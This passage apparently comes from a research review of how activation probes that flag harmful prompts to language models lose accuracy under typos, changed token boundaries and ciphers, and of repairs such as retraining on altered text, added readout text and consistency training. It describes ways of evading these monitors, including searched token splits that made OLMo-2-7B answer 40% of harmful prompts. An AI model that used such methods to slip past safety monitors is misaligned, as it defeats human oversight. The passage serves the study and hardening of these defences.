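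For comparison, David and colleagues give an angle of 34.6° between the activations of two unrelated prompts. *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a Zenity Labs post about the study, concludes that a typo moves an activation further than a completely different prompt would. But the two angles come from different token positions. David and colleagues list the 34.6° with measurements at the end of the user's message, where every prompt has the same marker token. Activations at identical tokens tend to be similar, whereas a typo replaces the token itself.

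The end of the message is also where a last-token probe takes its activation. The table shows how far four kinds of error rotated that activation in Llama's last layer.

| Error | Distance from the end | Rotation at the end | Share of the angle between unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° | 10% |
| Neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° | 14% |
| Full stop instead of question mark | 1 token | 7.9° | 23% |
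| A rarer punctuation error | 1 token | 26.4° | 76% |

The first two angles are small because the effect of an error fades quickly. About ten tokens after a typo, the rotation was less than 15% of its size at the typo, and it kept shrinking slowly. Qwen and Gemma showed much the same pattern, although in two of Qwen's middle layers the rotation grew again at some distances before falling further. The two punctuation errors started at very different angles but faded at almost the same relative rate.

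The effects of several typos add up. Two typos about two tokens apart produced roughly 1.6 times as much rotation as one, and two typos 15 or 25 tokens apart produced 1.8–2.0 times as much.

In a short message, a typo's effect on the activations has little text over which to fade. When David and colleagues asked Llama "What is the capital of Crance?", the activation at the end pointed 44.2° away from the one for the correctly spelled question. Llama replied that the user probably meant France and gave the right answer.

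### From an angle to a score

Two activations of the same length R, separated by an angle θ, form two sides of an isosceles triangle. The third side is the distance between them:

‖x′ − x‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

The distance is 2R sin 5° ≈ 0.17R for a 10° rotation and 2R sin 15° ≈ 0.52R, about three times as far, for a 30° rotation. David and colleagues report angles because the corresponding cosine similarities, 0.985 and 0.866, make the two rotations look much more alike.

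A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, so moving the activation to x′ changes the score by w·(x′ − x). The size of this change can't exceed the length of w multiplied by the distance between x and x′. Suppose that the activation has length 1, w has length 10, and a malicious message scores 1 above the threshold. A rotation of 4.7° moves the activation by 0.08 and can lower the score by at most 0.8, so the probe still flags the message. A rotation of 26.4° moves it by 0.46 and could lower the score by as much as 4.6, which would put the message below the threshold.

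The actual change is usually much smaller than this limit. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and moving them in a random direction would typically change the score by about 1/64 of the maximum. The angles alone therefore aren't enough to predict how many messages a probe will miss.

### Misses at a strict threshold

David and colleagues counted the probe's misses on 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, scams and hostile instructions hidden in emails or other material. The harmless messages ranged from programming questions to creative writing. The linear probe used Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activation at the end of the user's message. They trained it on four fifths of the messages without adding any errors, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every message.

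They then added up to five small errors to each test message: a wrong key in the last word, another earlier in the message, a misplaced capital and two changes to the final punctuation. Some of these errors couldn't be made in every message, so an average of 3.3 characters changed per message.

| Measure | Original text | With typing errors | Missed per 10,000 malicious messages |
|---|---|---|---|
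| TPR at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% | 260, rising to 1,460 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% | 50, rising to 330 |
| AUROC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 | |

AUROC fell by only 0.55 percentage points. The probe scored the harmless message above the malicious one in 75 of every 10,000 random pairs of one malicious and one harmless message, up from 20.

Most scores hardly changed, and the median change was zero for both malicious and harmless messages. But on the probe's scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by at least 0.49 for the most affected 5% of malicious messages and rose by at least 0.185 for the most affected 5% of harmless ones. These large changes hardly affected AUROC but caused many misses at the strict threshold.

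Choosing a new threshold can't undo the loss. David and colleagues reset the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the altered harmless messages, and it still caught only 85.4% of the altered malicious ones. A service that kept its old threshold would probably also see more false alarms, because the typos raised some harmless messages' scores.

### How ordinary were the errors?

David and colleagues justify the test partly by claiming that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported this figure in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* after having GPT-4 examine 500 messages from a collection of chatbot conversations. Their count also included messages with unrelated content, so the share with typing errors must be lower.

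In *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), 37,370 volunteers copied sentences on a phone or similar device and left 2.3% of the text wrong. At that rate, a message of 145 characters would contain about 3.3 errors. The number of typos in the probe test is therefore plausible for two or three short sentences typed on a phone.

The placement of the errors is less typical. Most errors in the test fell in the last few words or the final punctuation, where they affect a last-token probe most, while accidental errors in a longer message would usually fall further from the end. David and colleagues call the combination a stress test and don't claim that it matches how any group of users types, so the average loss on real messages may be well below 12 points.

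### Did the models still understand the messages?

David and colleagues gave 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts to all three models, in the original spelling and in two altered versions. One version had the errors described above, and the other had a typo in every second word, far more than ordinary typing produces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each model's answers to the original and altered prompts, judging whether the model had interpreted both as the same request and whether the answers were equivalent in content, detail and willingness to help.

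Across 594 pairs of answers, the judge found the same interpretation in 94.6% and equivalent answers in 76.6%. These totals combine two quite different conditions:

| Errors | Same interpretation | Equivalent answers |
|---|---|---|
| A few, mostly near the end | 99% | 88% |
| In every second word | 91% | 66% |
| Both together | 94.6% | 76.6% |

Zenity's post attributes the 76.6% to the lighter errors alone, but that is the overall figure. When prompts had only a few errors, the models almost always understood the request, so lost meaning can't explain most of the probe's 12-point drop. Heavier errors changed the answers more often. Of the 294 pairs with harmful prompts, 15 went from refusal to compliance, mostly when every second word had a typo, and 12 went from compliance to refusal.

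These results rely on one automated judge and a separate, much smaller set of prompts than the probe test used. David and colleagues didn't count how many of the messages the probe missed would have received harmful answers. Llama would presumably have refused many of them, so the number of harmful answers would probably be lower than the 1,460 misses per 10,000.

### Reading more than one token

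If an error mostly affects the area around one token, it should weaken a probe that combines many tokens less. David and colleagues compared five probe designs, four of which combine tokens in ways that Kramár and colleagues had studied for Google's Gemini models. The table shows the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

| Probe | Tokens used | Errors mostly near the end | Typos in every second word |
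|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | last | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, averaged | last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, averaged | all | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention | all | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | all | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The last two designs also pass each activation through a small neural network before combining the results. MultiMax has ten scoring heads and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token.

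Suppose a message has 200 tokens, its average score is 1, and the threshold is 0. If errors near the end lower the scores of five tokens by 4 each, the average falls by 5 × 4 / 200 = 0.1, to 0.9, and the probe still flags the message. If typos throughout the message lower the scores of 100 tokens by 4 each, the average falls by 2, to −1, and the probe doesn't flag it.

This happens only if the typos tend to push scores in the same direction. If each token's score were equally likely to move up or down by 4, the changes would largely cancel, and the average would typically move by only about 0.2. The loss of 16.8 points therefore suggests that the typos had a consistent effect on the network's output. David and colleagues leave for future work whether typos also move activations in a common direction.

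David and colleagues attribute the loss to uniform averaging, which gives altered tokens as much weight as intact ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average over the last 16 tokens also weights tokens equally and lost only 4.5 points. The neural network may respond more erratically than a linear probe to activations unlike those in its training data. Late tokens may also contain more information about the whole message. Testing a linear probe on the average over the entire message would help separate these explanations, but they didn't do so.

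An attention probe can give less weight to altered tokens, and MultiMax needs only a few informative tokens to keep high scores. Both held up better than the last-token probe. In the last column, attention, MultiMax and the 16-token average differ too little to rank, because the results for attention and MultiMax varied by more than a point between rounds of testing.

The last-token probe did better with typos in every second word than with a few errors near the end, probably because of where the errors fell. The few errors near the end included a typo in the last word where possible, and often a punctuation change after it. Putting typos in every second word changes many more words, but it may not affect the last one and doesn't change the punctuation.

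Robustness to typos is only one reason to choose a probe design. In tests of cyberattack detection, Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe averaging over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A probe that used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3%. One version of MultiMax, another probe design, flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

### Would a larger classifier help?

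The simplicity of a linear formula does not seem to explain why the last-token probe failed. When David and colleagues replaced the probe with a neural network with 100 hidden units that used the same activation, the network lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe's 12.0.

Like the linear probe, the network was trained only on activations from text without added errors. A more flexible classifier can draw a more complicated boundary between the malicious and harmless examples in its training data, but it still has no information about where misspelled messages will fall. David and colleagues conclude that the position a probe reads matters more than how it classifies the activation. But when they later trained a linear probe at the same position on messages with errors, it recovered most of the loss. That activation must therefore still have contained much of the information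 needed to detect malicious messages, in a form the original probe had not learned to use.

### Training on altered text

For this first repair, David and colleagues added errors to the training messages and collected new activations. They used four kinds of error: a wrong key in the last word, a misplaced capital, an added or missing final full stop, and other changes to the final punctuation. Each had a 50% chance of appearing in a message, and every message received at least one. This trained the probe on many combinations of errors, so that it would not just learn to recognise one fixed pattern. They then tested it on the original combination of five errors.

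The retrained probe caught 93.8% of the altered malicious messages at 1% FPR, up from 85.4%, so retraining recovered about 70% of the loss. Its detection rate on text without added errors was almost unchanged, at 97.5%.

The test was fairly favourable to the repair, since most of the errors in the test were of kinds included in the probe's training. Even so, one punctuation error alone reduced detection to 93.8%, as low as all five errors together, although the training messages had included that error. The results also don't show how well the probe would handle a different kind of misspelling. Earlier machine translation experiments found that training on one kind of spelling error can give little protection against another.

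### Reading after the message

The second repair moves the readout position past the errors. The service adds a fixed text after the user's message, and the probe uses the activation at the last token of that text. The service discards the text before the model answers, as with the classification instruction that David and Fomin tested later.

Here the text is neutral, about 30 tokens long, and marked as coming from the system. It begins, "Before responding, take a moment to carefully reflect on the message above." The model doesn't have to process the user's message again, because the service keeps the intermediate results that attention needs in a key-value cache. The extra step took less than four milliseconds for a single request. But the probe has to be retrained, because activations at the new position are different.

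| Linear probe | Original text | With typing errors | Missed per 10,000 with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of message | 97.4% | 85.4% | 1,460 |
| End of message, trained on altered text | 97.5% | 93.8% | 616 |
| End of added text | 99.3% | 98.65% | 135 |

With the added text, the errors lowered detection by 0.6 points, 95% less than without it. The probe also missed fewer messages with errors than the original probe missed among messages without errors.

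Distance from the errors is one reason for the improvement, but probably not the only one. Marking the added text as a system message, rather than placing it inside the user's message, roughly halved the remaining rotation. In the last layer, this reduced the rotation by about 9°, which implies that about 9° remained. A typo ten tokens before the end caused only 4.7° of rotation in the earlier measurements, although the prompts and typo positions may have differed. The retrained probe may therefore also have used directions that the remaining rotation affected less.

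David and colleagues report both repairs only for errors near the end of the message. With typos in every second word, moving the readout position would still increase its distance from each typo, but the activation there would be computed from a message with errors throughout.

### Unfamiliar datasets

In the results so far, the test messages came from the same datasets as the training messages. David and colleagues also tested the probes with Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out method. Before they added any errors, the five designs had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, compared with 0.998 for the linear probe in the main test. At 1% FPR, the linear probe caught an average of 38.9% of malicious messages in the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign ones.

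Typing errors lowered this to 35.4%. The loss of 3.5 points was smaller than the 12 points in the main test only because the probe was already missing so many malicious messages. On the two datasets where it worked best, detection fell from 93.5% to 85.4% and from 82.4% to 71.2%. On the two where it worked worst, detection could hardly fall because the probe had caught less than 3% of malicious messages even without typos.

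The added text improved detection here too, from 38.9% to 47.2% on messages without typos and from 35.4% to about 43% on messages with them. But it didn't reduce the effect of typos, which lowered detection by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 without it. The 95% reduction in the main test therefore may not carry over to messages from new sources.

Even the improvement on text without errors is uncertain. In their later study, which didn't test typos, David and Fomin added a similar neutral text and tested probes on datasets left out of training. The added text lowered TPR at 1% FPR by 9.1 points for Llama but raised it by 4.7 points for Qwen and 17.3 points for Gemma. The wording and the datasets differed from those in *Latent Undertow*, and either difference could explain why the result for Llama changed direction. A developer would have to test the added text on their own model and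 data.

### How far do the results generalise?

The rotations appeared in three model families, but all the detection rates come from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model that is small by current standards. Middle layers often represent meaning more consistently, so a probe's detection rate might fall less there. Fomin found the last layer competitive on unfamiliar datasets, which makes it a sensible choice for this probe, but David and colleagues didn't compare layers on misspelled text.

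Evidence from a different task also suggests that typos can weaken probes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones in ten models from four families. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation, then measured perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the text harder to predict. The probes' AUROC generally fell as perplexity rose.

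Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the data, so unfamiliar errors can't explain the whole decline. The activations themselves separated true and false statements less clearly. The decline was similar for questions that the model normally answered correctly, and it was steepest in the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters, so larger models may not make probes more robust. But typos may weaken harm probes less, because a harmful request often contains several signs of its purpose, while a single misspelled name can obscure whether a statement is true.

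David and colleagues also added their errors without looking at the probe's scores, so their figures describe careless typing better than deliberate evasion. Someone trying to evade a probe could choose errors for their effect on its scores, as researchers did against text classifiers in the earlier experiments with film reviews. David and colleagues cite other research in which changes aimed at harmful keywords lowered probe accuracy by about 15 percentage points across four models.

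Unlike the typos in the rotation measurements, some typos in the detection tests probably also changed how the tokenizer split words. David and colleagues didn't measure how much of the 12-point loss came from the new token boundaries and how much from the changed characters.

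## Can changing only the token boundaries hide harm from a probe?

Changing only the token boundaries can hide harm from a probe, at least in the one model where researchers have tested this. Wolf and colleagues trained a probe that recognised every harmful prompt in their test set when the prompts were tokenized normally. When an automated search split the same prompts into different tokens, the probe recognised fewer than a third of them.

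Unlike a typo, retokenization leaves every character in place, so these misses must come from which tokens the model receives and how many, rather than from a missing letter or an ambiguous word.

### Measuring the change

Depth, the number of added tokens, can be written as

d(t) = |t| − |t_c|

Here t is the new token sequence, t_c is the canonical one, and the bars denote the number of tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small vocabulary that contains "revolution" as a single token. Splitting the word into `re` + `v` + `ol` + `ution` gives four tokens, so the depth is 3. Splitting it into its ten letters gives a depth of 9.

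Two retokenizations of the same depth can have very different effects. Wolf and colleagues tested 526 single splits (depth 1) in 20 harmless sentences and measured how each split changed the probability that the base version of OLMo-2-7B assigned to a fixed continuation of the sentence. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of the splits made it more likely. But splitting "river" into `riv` + `er` in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" made the continuation about 56 times less likely. A search can therefore find splits that disrupt the model much more than random splits of the same depth.

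### Who can choose the tokens?

Ordinary chat services tokenize the text themselves, so a user can choose the tokens only with a private copy of the model or a service that accepts token numbers as input. OpenAI's API reference page *Create completion* lists arrays of tokens among the accepted inputs, but the only models it names are older ones, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

People who run their own copy of a model can remove the probe, so deliberate retokenization matters mostly for hosted services that accept tokens as input. Such a service could undo it by converting the tokens back to text and tokenizing the text again.

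Unusual token boundaries can also appear without any attempt at evasion. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, describes a model writing "HAVING" as `H` + `AVING`, although the tokenizer would split it into `HAV` + `ING`. A probe that monitors answers as the model writes them will sometimes read activations from such sequences. If developers save only the text of the answers and tokenize it again to train the probe, the training data won't include these sequences.

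### What happened to the probe

Wolf and colleagues ran the probing experiment on the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B. They trained a linear classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, all in canonical tokens, using the last layer's activation at the prompt's final token. That token isn't part of the request, but of the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A second probe sorted harmful prompts into six topics, such as fraud or misinformation.

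They then tested both probes on 63 other harmful prompts. For the targeted version, an automated search chose splits that made the model more likely to answer the request. The random version of each prompt had the same depth as the targeted one.

| Tokens | Harmful prompts recognised | Topic identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random splits | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Targeted splits of the same depth | 31.7% | 58.7% |

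Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. Random splits lowered the accuracy of both probes, so they disturbed the activations in a fairly general way. Targeted splits lowered the harm probe's accuracy by another 29 percentage points but changed the topic probe's score by only one prompt.

It makes sense that the search left the topic intact, because the model can't give a useful answer to a request it has misread. When Wolf and colleagues ran a search against the topic probe instead, it changed that probe's answer on 36 of the 49 prompts the probe had classified correctly. The harm probe still recognised 90% of the prompts. This result comes from an early run with a formatting error. They later corrected the error and repeated the main measurements, but not all the supporting ones.

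The targeted splits also led the model to give unsafe answers to 40.0% of the 200 harmful prompts, up from none with canonical tokens. Random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens produced unsafe answers in 22.8% of attempts. The answers were labeled by Llama Guard 3, a text classifier. In a hand check of 56 answers it had labeled unsafe, only 39 gave the harmful help requested, so the true rates are probably lower.

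In the early run, the probe detected about 40% of all the targeted prompts but only 17% of those that got an unsafe answer, so it missed more of the prompts that mattered most. The probe's score on the canonical version was barely better than chance at predicting which prompts these would be (AUROC 0.51 to 0.53).

All these figures are for harmful prompts at a fixed threshold. Without the probe's scores for retokenized harmless prompts, it isn't clear how many of the missed prompts a new threshold could catch while keeping false positives low.

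### Is the signal gone?

Wolf and colleagues conclude that the signal is missing from the activations, rather than present in a direction the probe doesn't use, because a newly trained probe did no better on the unmodified model. But they trained the new probe on canonical prompts, so it had no more chance than the original to learn what retokenized prompts look like. Training a probe on retokenized prompts would be a better test. David and colleagues recovered most of the loss from typing errors by training on altered text, so some of the loss here may be recoverable too.

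A steering experiment gives clearer evidence about the model's behaviour. Steering means adding a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations and observing what changes. Wolf and colleagues subtracted the average layer-16 activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then added this difference while the model answered the 80 retokenized prompts that had led to unsafe answers.

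The model now refused 79% of these prompts and gave unsafe answers to only 5%. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals, and 92.5% of the answers were still unsafe. So the model could still refuse, but the retokenized prompts didn't trigger a refusal without steering. Steering would make a poor defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts in the early run.

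### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Wolf and colleagues call their detector a refusal probe, although they trained it with labels for harmful and harmless prompts. When the prompts were in canonical tokens, the model refused at least 97% of the harmful ones and 3% of ordinary harmless instructions. A probe trained on such data can classify nearly every prompt correctly by detecting that the model is about to refuse. A probe that relies on this will miss a harmful prompt if a change to it stops the model from refusing, even if the model's activations still represent the harm.

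In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the signals for harmfulness and refusal can be distinct. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template. Both positions have access to the full request. But when the researchers removed the template tokens after the request, models became much less likely to refuse, which suggests that the decision to refuse sometimes forms at those tokens.

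To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused.

| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the prompt |
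|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | closer to harmful requests | closer to answered requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | closer to harmless requests | closer to refused requests |

Activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused. For Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were almost at right angles.

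Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions affect the model differently. They described a request and asked the model whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

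The second result is harder to interpret because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction may push the model towards that word regardless of whether it represents the request as harmful. This would explain why the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No" on harmful requests. A direction that made the model represent requests as more harmful should have made "Certainly" more likely.

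### Where should a harm probe read?

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a longer post about the work, reports that of the positions examined, only the last token of the request grouped prompts by harmfulness. That makes it the obvious place for a harm probe. The researchers also found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so a probe at this position may need training examples from many kinds of harm.

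Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on this principle. On Qwen2, it recognised 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

But the last token of the request is also more exposed to surface changes, because it may be part of a misspelled or split word, while the template tokens after it stay the same. David and colleagues found that typing errors had the largest effect near the altered word, and they improved detection by reading activations further away from it. A position that represents harm well on plain text could therefore work poorly on altered text. Wolf and colleagues placed their probe only at the end of the prompt, so it is unknown how well a probe at the end of the request would work after retokenization.

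The harmfulness signal also isn't fully independent of the model's decision to refuse. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests in blunter and in more indirect language without changing their purpose. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, a version of Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those it answered. These rewrites changed the wording, not just the spelling, encoding or tokenization, but they show that recognition of harm can weaken along with refusal.

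It may help to run the probe on the model's answer as well as the prompt. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal signals in five model families. Some prompts suppressed the harmfulness signal before the model began to answer, but the signal reappeared in the activations as the model wrote harmful content. A detector running during the answer could still stop it partway through.

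### Training the model to ignore token boundaries

Another approach is consistency training, which teaches a model to treat an altered prompt as it already treats the original, so that its activations depend less on how the text is split into tokens.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a version of consistency training that works on activations. They first tested it without training, on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. When they replaced the model's activations with those from the same question without the suggestion, Gemma 2 2B avoided the wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training can make the model produce such activations without the replacement.

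Wolf and colleagues applied the method to retokenization. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a reference and gave it the canonical prompt. A second copy, the student, received the same prompt in other tokens, and training reduced the difference between the two. In the activation version, the difference in one layer is

D = ‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖²

where h is the reference's activation at the final prompt token and h′ is the student's. For h = (3, 4) and h′ = (3, 3), D is 1/25 = 0.04. The method averages D over all the layers. An output version instead compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token, at every step of an answer written by the reference.

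For each prompt, the program drew eight random tokenizations and trained on the two with the largest differences, together with the canonical one:

L = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

Here d₀ is the difference on the canonical prompt, and d₁ and d₂ are the two largest of the other eight differences. Including d₀ discourages the student from changing its normal behaviour. If d₀, d₁ and d₂ are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, the loss L is about 0.57. Using only the two largest of the eight saved computation but didn't measurably improve robustness over training on all eight.

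The method needs no labels or written refusals, because the reference model already refuses most harmful prompts when they are tokenized canonically. The student only has to behave the same way when the tokenization changes.

### Why only the prompt changes

Wolf and colleagues retokenized the prompts but kept the answers in canonical tokens. They show in Proposition 2 that this doesn't change the lowest achievable training loss, which is H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the answer X that remains given the text of the prompt Z. The way a prompt is divided into tokens adds no information about the answer beyond what is in the text, so a perfect model could predict the answer equally well from any tokenization.

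Retokenizing the answers would raise that minimum. If an answer had four equally likely tokenizations, even a model that predicted every word correctly could not predict which tokenization would appear, and this would add log 4 ≈ 1.39 to its loss. Models trained on heavily retokenized answers also produced up to 92% of their tokens in non-canonical form, compared with less than 0.1% for models trained with only the prompts retokenized.

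The proposition describes the best possible model, so it doesn't guarantee that a real model will keep all its abilities after fine-tuning on a few thousand prompts.

### Results, and the need for harmful prompts

The main training run on OLMo-2-7B used 5,600 prompts, 1,547 of them harmful. Wolf and colleagues then ran a new targeted search against each trained model and applied the original harm probe without retraining it.

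| Training | Unsafe answers with targeted splits | Harmful prompts recognised by the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 31.7% |
| Output version, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| Output version, harmful and harmless prompts | 2.0% | 92.1% |
| Activation version, harmful and harmless prompts | 3.8% | 98.4% |

Another output version, which used only the tokens the reference had chosen, lowered unsafe answers to 3.0%. The differences between the three versions are too small to rank them. The probe's recovery shows that the harmful prompts' activations had returned to the side of its boundary they were on before retokenization. But the search was for prompts that the model would answer, so these results don't show how the probe would perform against a search for prompts that lower its score.

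Training on harmless prompts alone reduced D, the average difference between last-layer activations, from 0.583 to 0.133 for harmful prompts with targeted splits, but the probe hardly improved. Adding harmful prompts to the training reduced D to 0.013. The differences left after harmless-only training were apparently still in directions the probe uses. Overall similarity between activations is therefore not a safe measure of whether a defence works.

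Training on mild retokenizations also gave weaker protection than training on heavier ones. When the training prompts averaged 1.28 times their normal number of tokens, 16.5% of targeted prompts still got unsafe answers. The share fell to 2.0% when the training prompts averaged 3.62 times their normal number.

For the output version, more tokenizations of the same prompts didn't make up for having fewer different prompts. In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, Wolf and colleagues cut the number of different prompts to an eighth and used eight times as many tokenizations of each. Unsafe answers rose from 2.2% to 20.6% with the output version. They stayed at about 1% with the activation version, which in this test was applied along the answer as well as at the end of the prompt.

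Steger and colleagues found a similar benefit from training on varied tokenizations in a different task. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on word games that test knowledge of spelling. Random tokenization reduced the model's accuracy by 29.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but a model fine-tuned on enough randomly split text was almost equally accurate however the words were divided.

### Does the protection extend to misspellings?

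Zheng and colleagues concluded that models treat text in unusual tokens as misspelled. If so, learning to ignore unusual token boundaries should also help with spelling errors. Wolf and colleagues tested this by replacing eight random characters in each of 200 harmful prompts and tokenizing the result normally. None of the training prompts contained such errors.

| Training | Unsafe answers, original spelling | Unsafe answers, eight characters replaced |
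|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Output version, harmless prompts only | not reported | 26.5% |
| Output version, harmful and harmless prompts | not reported | 0.0% |
| Activation version, harmful and harmless prompts | not reported | 1.0% |

The improvement again depended on harmful prompts. Refusals of misspelled harmless instructions stayed the same, so the improvement didn't come from refusing all misspelled text. But refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words rose by 6.4 percentage points when those prompts were misspelled. These figures are approximate, because the keyword search used to count refusals missed 7% to 31% of them in misspelled text, depending on the model.

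This experiment measured the models' answers but did not test the probe. If the probe mainly detects an approaching refusal, it should improve as the model starts refusing again, but confirming this would require running the probe on the misspelled prompts.

### Costs and other attacks

Training made all three models worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

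| Model | Training | Knowledge | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Output | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| | Activation | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Output | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| | Activation | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Output | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| | Activation | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

The losses on the two smaller models would rule out some of these versions for practical use. Gemma's mathematics score fell from 74.5% to about 20% with the activation version. Matching activations along the answer as well as at the end of the prompt reduced that loss to 7.7 points, but didn't protect as well against some other attacks. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words rose from 6% to 19% with the output version and to 11% with the activation version, while OLMo's stayed close to 6.5%.

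Wolf and colleagues also tested two attacks that change the text itself. One adds a string chosen by a search, and the other searches for damaging character substitutions. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Training | Added text | Chosen character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 65.5% | 50.0% |
| | Output | 81.6% | 41.6% |
| | Activation | 45.5% | 46.7% |
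| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| | Output | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| | Activation | 17.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 46.5% | 8.5% |
| | Output | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| | Activation | 24.5% | 15.5% |

Only the activation version reduced the success of added text on all three models. For jailbreaks, by contrast, Irpan and colleagues had found that training on outputs worked better than training on activations. Wolf and colleagues suggest that matching activations suits retokenization better because two tokenizations of the same text mean the same thing. A jailbreak adds new content, so there is less reason for the activations to match exactly.

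The last column is the most relevant to spelling. On OLMo, both versions almost eliminated unsafe answers to prompts with random character changes, but changes chosen by a search still succeeded more than 40% of the time. The search could make up to 20 substitutions instead of eight, so part of the difference may come from the number of changes rather than how they were chosen.

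## Can a probe detect harm written in a cipher?

A probe can probably detect harm written in a cipher if the model has learned to read that cipher. In the cipher experiment described earlier, He and colleagues' probe worked well only after they taught the model the ciphers. But some of the other evidence doesn't show whether the probe detects harm or ciphers. It is also unclear how well a probe works when the model doesn't decode a request until it has begun to reason or answer.

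As with lighter surface changes, if the model can't decode a ciphered request, there is little meaning for the probe to detect, but missing the request does little damage. If the model can decode it, the meaning must be somewhere in its activations, though not necessarily where the probe reads.

### A probe that scores every token

He et al. designed their probe mainly to detect requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Like the Iris probe, it is a streaming probe, which means it produces a score at every token. Its training labels apply only to whole exchanges between a user and the model, so the probe has to learn which tokens matter.

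At each token, the probe combines activations from all the model's layers and computes a linear score zₜ. It then averages the latest 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

An earlier design, SWiM (sliding window mean), uses the same averages but gives the highest ones much more weight in training. A few passages can then dominate, and the probe learns to react to keywords. For example, SWiM raised a false alarm when a novelist asked for help naming fictional diseases.

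He et al. instead score an exchange by the average of its eight highest windows, a method they call Top-K pooling. This is meant to require evidence from several places, but neighbouring windows overlap, so a single high-scoring token can raise all eight. Suppose every token scores −1 except one technical term, which scores 31. Each of the 16 windows containing that term averages (31 − 15) / 16 = 1, so the eight highest windows average 1, the same as the single highest.

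A second change discourages isolated peaks. During training, the probe pays a penalty proportional to the weighted variance of the window scores:

V = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here μ is the weighted mean of the scores, and the weight pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ / 2) is larger for higher-scoring windows. Two windows with scores of 2 and −2 give V ≈ 3.1, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give V ≈ 0.25. The penalty applies only to harmless exchanges, because a harmful exchange may contain a request in one place and further details in another, and smoothing its scores would lower the genuine peaks in those places.

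He et al. measured the improvement with log-space AUROC, which plots false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale to give more weight to the low ones. On the biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, SWiM scored 65.4%. Top-K pooling raised this to 78.8%, and adding the variance penalty raised it to 82.2%. A text classifier made by fine-tuning the same model scored 82.4%, but had 344 times as many trainable parameters.

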